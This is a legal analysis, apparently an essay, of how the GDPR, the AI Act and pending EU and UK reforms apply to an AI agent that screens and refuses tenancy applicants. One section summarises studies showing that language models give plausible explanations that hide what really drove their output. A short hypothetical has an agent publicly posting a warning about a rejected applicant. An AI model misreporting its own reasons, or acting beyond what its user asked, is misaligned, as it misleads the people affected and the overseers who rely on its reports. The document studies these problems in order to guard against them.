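One refusal can involve several outside companies, and the AEPD classifies them by what data they receive and what they do with it. A service that gives the agent today's exchange rate, without receiving anything that identifies the applicant, has no role under the GDPR. A translation service that receives the applicant's foreign bank statement is a processor. A public register that supplies information about her is a controller for its own records. If the whole agent is an online service, its supplier is usually a processor. The AEPD expects the controller to map these data flows and identify the role of each company, including any subcontractors.

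Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The clearest example is a supplier that uses the applicants' files to train its own models. The AEPD accepts that such further use can sometimes be lawful. The supplier would have to answer for the training, but that alone would not make it responsible for the refusals.

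Criteria are a harder case, for example if the rule about three months' income came from the supplier's system prompt and not from the agency's IT team. The European Data Protection Board says the controller must decide the essential means of processing, including which data to use, about whom, and for how long, but can leave technical details to a processor. A rule that determines which income counts, and so who gets a flat, looks much closer to an essential matter than to a technical detail, although the Board was not writing about system prompts.

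Not every supplier with a standard product is a controller. The Board allows a processor to offer a ready-made service if the customer receives a proper description of it and makes the final decision to use it. If the supplier showed the agency the three-month rule and the agency accepted it, the rule counts as the agency's own. The argument for treating the supplier as a controller is much stronger if the supplier keeps the system prompt secret, changes it without notice and applies its own idea of a good tenant for every customer, because the agency would then be using a criterion it had never seen. SCHUFA was in a similar position because its customers did not know how it had reached its scores.

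It is still unclear how a court would treat a hidden system prompt. The translator does not need to resolve this if the agency and the supplier are joint controllers, because the GDPR then lets her exercise her rights against either. If both are responsible for the same damage, she can claim full compensation from one of them, and the two can divide the liability between themselves.

### Private people with personal agents

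The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so someone who asks an agent to choose which cousins to invite to dinner is not a controller, even if the choice is unfair.

The household exemption is harder to apply to letting a room, because the GDPR's explanatory text excludes anything connected with a professional or commercial activity. Suppose a student asks her personal agent to pick a flatmate from thirty people who have written to her. She has a fair argument that the exemption covers her, because choosing someone to live with is highly personal, even though rent changes hands. A dentist who lets out three flats as an investment can't make that argument. Although he has nobody to tell him so, he is very probably a controller with the same duties under Article 22 as a letting agency.

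The Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about fellow parishioners on a public web page. In 2014 it reached the same conclusion about František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. If the student's agent posted a public warning about one of the people it turned down, the post would probably fall outside the exemption too. But Lindqvist chose to publish and Ryneš chose to film, whereas the student might learn of the post only when somebody complained.

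The exemption protects the user but not the company behind the agent, because the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. The ICO expects most people to get personal assistants from such companies, and these assistants may need information about the third parties their users deal with. The AEPD left domestic use out of its guidance but noted that such use may raise its own compliance questions.

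A rejected flatmate could therefore ask the supplier what it does with her messages for its own purposes, but she probably could not demand a human decision from anyone under Article 22. This leaves a modest gap in her protection, since the student could have rejected her for no reason even without using an agent.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

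The main high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness, but not private letting. An agent that predicts rent arrears may still count as assessing creditworthiness, and the Act's explanatory text mentions that a credit assessment can determine access to housing.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for uses listed in Annex III as 2 December 2027, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the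 delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The Act leaves the GDPR intact, and its explanatory text specifically preserves people's rights concerning solely automated decisions. This counts against an argument companies might make once the duties apply, that a decision under trained human oversight can no longer be "solely" automated.

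The content of the duties is an even better reason to reject the argument. Suppose the letting agency trains an employee to watch a dashboard that shows how many applicants the agent is refusing. She can halt the agent if the number jumps. She may be doing everything Article 26 requires without ever opening the translator's file. The legislators could have required a check of individual results, as they did in Article 14 for certain biometric identifications, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They did not require this for creditworthiness or recruitment.

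The two laws overlap, since data-protection regulators look for the same competence and authority in a reviewer that Article 26 requires. An employer that prepares properly for Article 26 will therefore have somebody capable of meaningful human involvement, though that person must still consider the case.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This could apply to a letting agency that uses a general-purpose agent to screen tenants. The European Union's amendments require the original provider to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the original provider's terms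 could therefore leave the letting agency with a provider's duties and no right to this help. It is unclear whether a manager can change a system's purpose just by typing a prompt, though a standing instruction to screen every applicant would make it easier to argue that she has.

### What the agency has to explain

If the refusal was automated, the translator can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025).

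A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although it had provided nothing more.

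CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert. He thought she needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, he also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

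The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because few people could use either to contest a decision. The complexity of the process is no excuse for not explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the favourable score it had shown CK and the profile that had lost her the contract.

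By this standard, a good answer to the translator would be short: "We require an income of three times the rent, which is €2,700 a month. The system counted only your last three months, when you averaged €2,100. It would have accepted you if you had averaged €2,700 in that period." She would see that her income over the year had played no part, and she would know what to argue. A letter stating that an AI system assessed her application using several factors would not meet the standard, and neither would sending her the whole system prompt and four hundred pages of logs.

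The agency can write that letter only if it knows about the three-month rule. A supplier may say that its system prompt is a trade secret, and Dun & Bradstreet made a similar objection. The CJEU held that a controller making this objection must give the allegedly secret information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as it might where an agent has ranked applicants. The Court also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

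Under this solution, the affected person may have to rely on an official to check what she can't see, and CK had already been waiting for years. It is still much better than letting the company decide what is secret. It also gives the letting agency a reason to insist on seeing the system prompt before it signs a contract, because otherwise it may owe an explanation it can't give.

### Records that would show who decided

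The right to this explanation applies only if the decision was automated, so an agency has an incentive to claim that a person made it. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and when they use an agent, their ability to do so depends mostly on what records they have saved.

| Record | What an investigator could learn | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each version of the system prompt, with its date and author | Which standing instructions applied that day and who wrote them | Whether the agent followed them |
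| The manager's prompt, and the files she had opened before typing it | What she asked for, and whether she knew anything about the applicant | What she had heard at a viewing or read on paper |
| The agent's tool calls and their results | Which data it obtained and what was missing | How much each item mattered |
| The time at which a reviewer opened and approved each case | That an approval after two seconds was not a review | Whether an approval after ten minutes was |
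| Changes that reviewers made, with their reasons | That they could disagree and sometimes did | How carefully they considered the cases they left alone |

Suppose these records exist for the translator. Somebody in IT added the three-month rule to the system prompt on 3 March. The manager typed her prompt at 9.02 on 14 September without having opened any applications. At 9.14 the agent retrieved twelve monthly statements, used the last three and drafted a refusal. The assistant opened the draft at 11.31 and sent it two seconds later, without opening the file. An investigator could conclude with some confidence that nobody had considered the translator's case, and could see who had added the rule that excluded her.

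Recorded times are much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did, because the assistant may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Recording what she looked at and having her write a sentence about the reason helps, although she can copy and paste that sentence.

The agency should save what the agent retrieved through its tool calls as well as where it looked, because a web page may have changed by the time anyone complains. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose system judges a potential tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the system uses only a few sources the company has approved, the company can trace the mistake. A future agent might collect data from a vast number of places and draw its own inferences, which would make both the original error and its effects hard to find and correct.

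All this recording intrudes first on the privacy of staff. The AEPD values logs for tracing what happened and deterring abuse, but warns that they can turn into hyper-surveillance of the people who use the agent. It recommends collecting only what traceability and security require, replacing names with codes and setting dates for deletion. An agency can store the key to the codes separately and use it only when there is a complaint. The AEPD also suggests that components shared between tasks, such as the language model, should keep almost no data, with the content going into a separate log for each task under the controller's own rules. This would also leave the evidence with the agency rather than its supplier.

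It is hard to say how long to keep the logs. The AI Act's minimum will be six months, but OQ, who was refused a loan in 2018, didn't get her final judgment from the Wiesbaden court until 2025. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so an agency can't simply save everything for a decade. A sensible compromise would be to keep a compact record of each refusal for as long as the applicant could bring a claim, and to delete the bulky logs sooner unless she complains.

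### Can the translator see the prompt?

The AEPD notes that an access request can cover prompts. This is clearest when the prompt is about somebody. "I have a bad feeling about application 63" is information about that applicant, even though it is an opinion and doesn't name her. The Court of Justice held in Nowak (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and the same seems true of the manager's remark about the applicant.

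The instruction "Refuse those likely to fall behind" isn't about anyone in particular, so the translator probably could not obtain it as her own personal data. If the refusal was automated, she could still learn the substance of the instruction, because it is one of the principles the agency applied to her. If the agency says its criteria were "affordability and references" when the prompt mentioned neither, it has not explained the procedure it used.

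The applicant generally doesn't have to give a reason for her request, though the AEPD's phrase "duly justified" might suggest otherwise. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted a copy of his dental records did not have to explain why, even if he was planning to sue.

The translator may also want to know who typed the prompt. In another case from 2023, a former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who was also its customer, asked which of his colleagues had looked at his data. The Court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so. If they had acted on the bank's instructions, he was entitled to their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' interests had to be taken into account. The translator can probably find out that a manager gave an instruction on the morning of 14 September, but to get the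 manager's name, she would need to show why the agency's own answer was not enough.

A prompt is also information about the person who wrote it, so the manager could ask for her own prompts, for instance if the agency tried to dismiss her over them.

### When nobody can repeat the result

Even with perfect records, an agency may be unable to reproduce the agent's refusal of the translator, because the agent's output varies between runs and the supplier may have updated the model. The AEPD recommends that controllers, besides saving the settings, decide for themselves when updates take effect and keep a way to return to earlier versions. An agency using a hosted service can control updates and return to earlier versions only as far as the supplier allows.

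The difficulty of reproducing an agent's run is a limited problem, because a human assistant's work can't be rerun either, and courts manage with documents and witnesses. The agency most needs a record of the original run. Repeating the run helps check that record, and an unstable result is itself informative. If the agent refuses the translator in 11 of 20 runs on the same file, the outcome of her application was close to chance, and the agency would find it hard to defend the refusal as fair, whatever reason the agent gave at the time.

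### Reasons that a model gives for its own output

Asking the agent is the easiest way to get an explanation, but its answer, though usually fluent, may not describe what determined the result.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and in their explanations they defended the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

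Developers have since replaced these models, and their successors may be more or less reliable in this respect. Exam questions also differ greatly from tenancy applications. But the letting agency manager's comment that she had a bad feeling about application 63 could act like the hints, pushing the agent towards a refusal that it then justifies without mentioning her comment.

This is a legal problem because the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles *actually* applied. A plausible explanation the model composed afterwards does not qualify, even if the agency believes it. The ICO expects agents to document their own decisions in a readable, verifiable and accurate form, and suggests that organisations may need a separate monitoring system to interpret the logs. If that monitor is another language model, it would have to compare the stated reasons with the tool calls and results,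 because reading the reasons alone could lead it to repeat the same mistake and make it seem more credible.

The Court's suggestion of telling someone how different data would have changed the result points to a better method, because it does not depend on the model's explanation of its own decision. Suppose the prompt was "refuse those likely to fall behind", and the agent's stated reason for refusing the translator was that she had moved house four times. The agency runs her application 20 times unchanged, and the agent refuses her 19 times. It refuses her in 18 of 20 runs with two of the moves removed, and in 2 of 20 runs with a higher income in the last three months. Her recent income mattered a great deal and those two moves hardly at all, so a letter giving her moves as the reason would have misled her.

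The method depends on thinking of the right thing to change and having the same or a very similar version of the agent. But it takes an afternoon, and the agency could do it for every applicant who asks why she was refused.

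## What follows once a decision counts as automated

If no exception in Article 22 covers the letting agency's automated refusals, they are all unlawful, even those that any sensible manager would have made. The agency therefore has a strong reason to claim that the manager made the decisions.

Even if that claim succeeds, the agency may have to carry out an impact assessment, a written study of the risks. The GDPR requires one before an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases serious decisions on the results. That rule does not include the word "solely", so the duty may apply even if a person reads every file.

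### Contract, law and consent

Article 22(2) allows an automated decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the affected person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

A letting agency would probably try the contract exception first, but would have trouble showing that using an agent was "necessary". Being quicker and cheaper than an assistant isn't enough. The Article 29 Working Party told controllers to consider whether a less intrusive method would do. It said automation might be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, who could not realistically find the suitable candidates without an automatic first sift. The letting agency has 200 applications, which an assistant could read in about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

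Also, the landlord signs the lease, not the agency. The exception covers a contract between the affected person and "a data controller", so the agency may be able to rely on the lease if the landlord is a controller too.

The second exception applies only when a law authorises the decision. Germany used it for credit scoring in § 37a, and the GDPR's explanatory text mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion. The authorising law must also contain safeguards, so a general rule that landlords may choose their tenants would not be enough.

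Consent has to be freely given. An applicant who must either accept the AI agent or give up the flat has little choice, particularly in a city where flats are scarce. The agency could let her choose between an answer from the agent today and one from a person by Friday. She would then have a real choice, provided that the agency did not let all the flats before Friday.

Even where an exception applies, the agency needs a further legal ground to base the decision on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership. Either the person must have explicitly consented to that use, or a law must permit it for reasons of substantial public interest. The agency must have suitable safeguards in both cases.

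This limit is hard to respect when an agent reads bank statements, because the translator's statements may show union dues, a bill from a clinic or a monthly gift to a mosque. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that information counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. The agency therefore can't assume that a file contains no sensitive data just because it has no box marked "religion". The agent may have seen the gift to the mosque without basing the refusal on it, but the agency would find that hard to prove. Removing such payments before the agent reads the file would be safer.

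### A person who comes after the refusal

If the agency relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the translator at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her view and to contest the decision.

This intervention comes after the decision and only for people who ask, so the decision remains automated. Meaningful human involvement comes before the decision and covers every applicant. The same assistant could do either job. Suppose the agent refuses 190 of the 200 applicants. All 190 get a human judgement if the assistant considers their cases before the emails go out, but only 19 get one if she waits for complaints and one in ten complains.

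The later review has the advantage that the applicant can contribute to it. The translator can explain that a client paid late in August and send the invoice. An assistant who read only the file before the refusal might never have learned this.

The agency may have let the flat to someone else by then, though. The GDPR generally gives a controller a month to respond to a request of this kind, and two more if the request is complex, while an agency can let a flat in a day. If the translator wins her argument in the fifth week, she may be found an acceptable tenant and still not get the flat. The agency could avoid this by marking the refusals as provisional and holding the flats for a few days, but Article 22 does not expressly require that.

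### Whether the translator has to object

Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this is a prohibition that controllers must obey unprompted or a right that has no effect until the person invokes it. On the second reading, automated decisions would be lawful until somebody objected, and the safeguards would matter much more.

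Luca Tosoni defended the second reading in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021). The article's wording supports him, and so does its place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. A directive on police use of personal data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to *prohibit* automated decisions unless the law authorises them. This suggests that the legislators would have used similar wording in the GDPR if they had wanted a ban.

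Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argued that Article 22 is a prohibition rather than a right to object, and the Article 29 Working Party agreed. The exceptions are the best evidence for this reading. If a controller could automate any decision until someone objected, it would rarely need that person's consent first. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would also work oddly, because they apply only where the controller relies on a contract or consent. Someone who had consented would be entitled to a hearing, while someone who had never been asked could only object.

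A right that the translator must invoke is also of little practical use if she doesn't know that it applies to her. She received an ordinary email and has no reason to suspect that an agent wrote it.

In paragraph 52 of the credit-scoring ruling, the Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a regulator can act on its own initiative. The word "right" still has some force, because an applicant can also invoke the article herself. But the ruling discourages the agency from admitting that its decisions are automated. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the agency could run its agent openly and have the assistant handle the few applicants who objected.

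### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has removed most of that burden. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now generally make automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The test is roughly how European regulators had already interpreted the word "solely". The ICO's strict view of spot checks and late reviews comes from its draft guidance on this test. The letting manager's prompt would probably not count as meaningful involvement in London, just as it would not in Madrid, but the consequences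 in London would be much milder.

Under Article 22C, the agency would have to tell the translator about the decision and let her make representations, get human intervention, and contest the outcome. It would not have to prove that using the agent was necessary.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or allows the decision. This rule could apply to many agents. The new freedom may not cover a British letting agency that gives its AI agent whole bank statements, because some of the refusals are based partly on a payment to a clinic.

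Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore decide whether a prompt counts, for example by providing that an exact income rule in the prompt is enough. That would give agencies certainty, but it could also reclassify thousands of refusals as human decisions without any further human review of the cases.

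John Edwards, the Information Commissioner while the bill was before Parliament, thought the reform struck a good balance between the benefits of automation and the protection of sensitive data. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that it left people to defend themselves against unfair decisions. Both descriptions are fair, because the reform gives the translator a procedure but depends on her using it.

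### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, part of the Digital Omnibus, moved partly in the same direction. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package of changes to several laws that the Commission said would save €5 billion by 2029. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions in Article 22 with a statement that a serious decision may rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies.

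AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Logically, "may, only where" and "may not, unless" allow the same decisions. But courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might interpret a list of permitted cases more broadly.

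The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, had the same concern. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026*, issued in February, proposed that a serious decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applied. They also wanted the explanatory text to confirm that people could still invoke Article 22 as a right.

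The Commission's more important change would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The agency would then not be barred from using its agent merely because an assistant could have read the 200 applications.

The EDPB and EDPS agreed that the mere theoretical possibility of a human decision should not rule out automation, and they welcomed a clarification. But they found it confusing to put "necessary" and "regardless" in the same provision, and recommended moving the clarification to the explanatory text. They also wanted automation to count as necessary only if the controller had no equally effective and less intrusive means, "automated or not". The Commission's explanatory text required controllers to choose the less intrusive option only among equally effective automated solutions.

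Those three words could decide the outcome for the letting agency. Under the Commission's version, the agency would compare its AI agent only with other software, such as a simple income check. Under the version that the EDPB and EDPS preferred, it would also have to compare the AI agent with a human assistant who reads the files. The agency could argue that an assistant who needs 33 hours to read 200 applications is too slow to be equally effective, but it could not argue this if it had only six applications for one flat.

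The member states went back to wording the rule as a right, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed their retreat from the Commission's version. But the draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept at least the explanatory text on contracts, which states that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have taken. That text still compares only automated solutions with each other, so the member states had not adopted the words "automated or not".

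The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from earlier that month, lists more than a dozen ways the draft would simplify the GDPR, but the list omits Article 22. The presidency apparently regarded the contract wording as a clarification rather than a new freedom for business. The note also records complaints that the proposal had no impact assessment. Without one, the negotiators had no official estimate of how many more decisions companies would automate.

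Supporters of a bolder reform were disappointed with the Council's work on the whole package. The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called it a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the law and lengthening the explanatory text, which gave regulators more power to interpret the law. His complaint would apply to the contract clarification if that clarification ended up only in the explanatory text. Explanatory text guides courts but doesn't bind them, so a company that relied on it to automate decisions could still lose in court.

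The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's agreed position in October, but White's account of the position's main points did not mention Article 22. The European Parliament still had no position, and its members had tabled over 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In March, national leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. The present Article 22 continues to apply until the institutions agree on a text.

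| Version | Form of the rule | A contract decision that a human could also have made |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR now in force | A right, which the Court of Justice treats as a prohibition with exceptions | The controller must show that automation is necessary; the article does not mention the human alternative |
| Commission, November 2025 | Permission, only where an exception applies | The human alternative does not count against automation |
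| EDPB and EDPS, February 2026 | An express prohibition with exceptions, and a right people can invoke | The human alternative counts if it is equally effective and less intrusive |
| Council of the EU, draft of June 2026 | A right with exceptions | The explanatory text allows automation despite the human alternative |
| European Parliament | No agreed position by 22 October 2026 | No agreed position |
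| United Kingdom, since February 2026 | Permission with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | No need to show necessity, unless the decision uses sensitive data |

Another part of the package affects people who suspect that a machine refused them. The Commission proposed letting controllers reject an access request as abusive if the person was pursuing something other than data protection. A controller might have rejected the translator's request on that ground if she wanted her file for a discrimination claim. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the Court of Justice allows people to request their data for other purposes. The Council's June draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example where a person offers to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

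The other part would excuse some businesses from giving customers the usual privacy information, if they collect little data and have a direct and clearly limited relationship with the customer. Both the Commission and the Council excluded businesses that make automated decisions from this exemption. The exclusion is sensible, but it would give small firms one more reason to say that a person decided.

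### What each rule encourages

Suppose the letting agency must handle 190 refusals and cares only about staff time. An assistant who reads every file properly, at ten minutes each, needs almost 32 hours. Clicking "approve" every two seconds takes a little over six minutes. If the agency instead automates openly and 19 applicants complain, the assistant needs under five hours to handle the complaints. This assumes fifteen minutes per complaint, the time the German committee allowed for challenges to credit scores.

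Under a strict ban with no exception available, the agency must read the files to refuse people lawfully, and pretending to read them saves it almost 32 hours. Under the British rule it can automate lawfully, so pretending saves it less than five hours. The incentive to pretend is much smaller but remains, and an agency that pretends also avoids telling applicants about the agent.

Whether the ban or the British rule is better for applicants depends on how many agencies obey the ban. An agency that obeys it gives all 190 applicants a human judgement, while one that only pretends to obey gives none of them a human judgement and can dismiss a complaint by replying that a human has already decided. Under the British rule, 19 applicants get a human judgement. Measured only by how many applicants get one, the ban does better if more than one agency in ten obeys it.

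That threshold depends on the assumption that one applicant in ten complains. It also leaves out two opposing effects. Applicants with a good reason to complain are more likely to complain, so the 19 reviews would probably correct more mistakes than 19 chosen at random. But permission would tempt honest agencies to stop reading files, and some of the applicants who lost that protection would be the least likely to complain, for instance because they don't speak the language well.

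The ICO's findings on recruitment offer a little evidence of how organisations behave under a ban. They date from before the British reform took effect, so the old rule evidently had not stopped employers from automating decisions without realising it. Permission would not have made these employers candid, because they did not know they had anything to disclose. They needed a clearer test of what counts as human involvement, which both systems still need.

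The Uber fine shows what people would lose if the law permitted automated decisions instead of prohibiting them. Under a rule like the British one, Uber could in principle have let software suspend drivers, as long as it told them and gave them a way to challenge the suspension. Its failure to inform them would still have been a breach. But Uber would not have needed a person to review each case first, and a wrongly suspended driver would have earned nothing through Uber while waiting for an answer.

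Permission with safeguards therefore works best where a later review can undo the harm. A bank that wrongly refuses a credit card can issue it a week later, with little loss to the customer. A driver can get their account back but not the week's lost fares, unless Uber compensates them. The translator cannot get the flat once somebody else has moved in, so human judgement helps her most before the agent sends its email.
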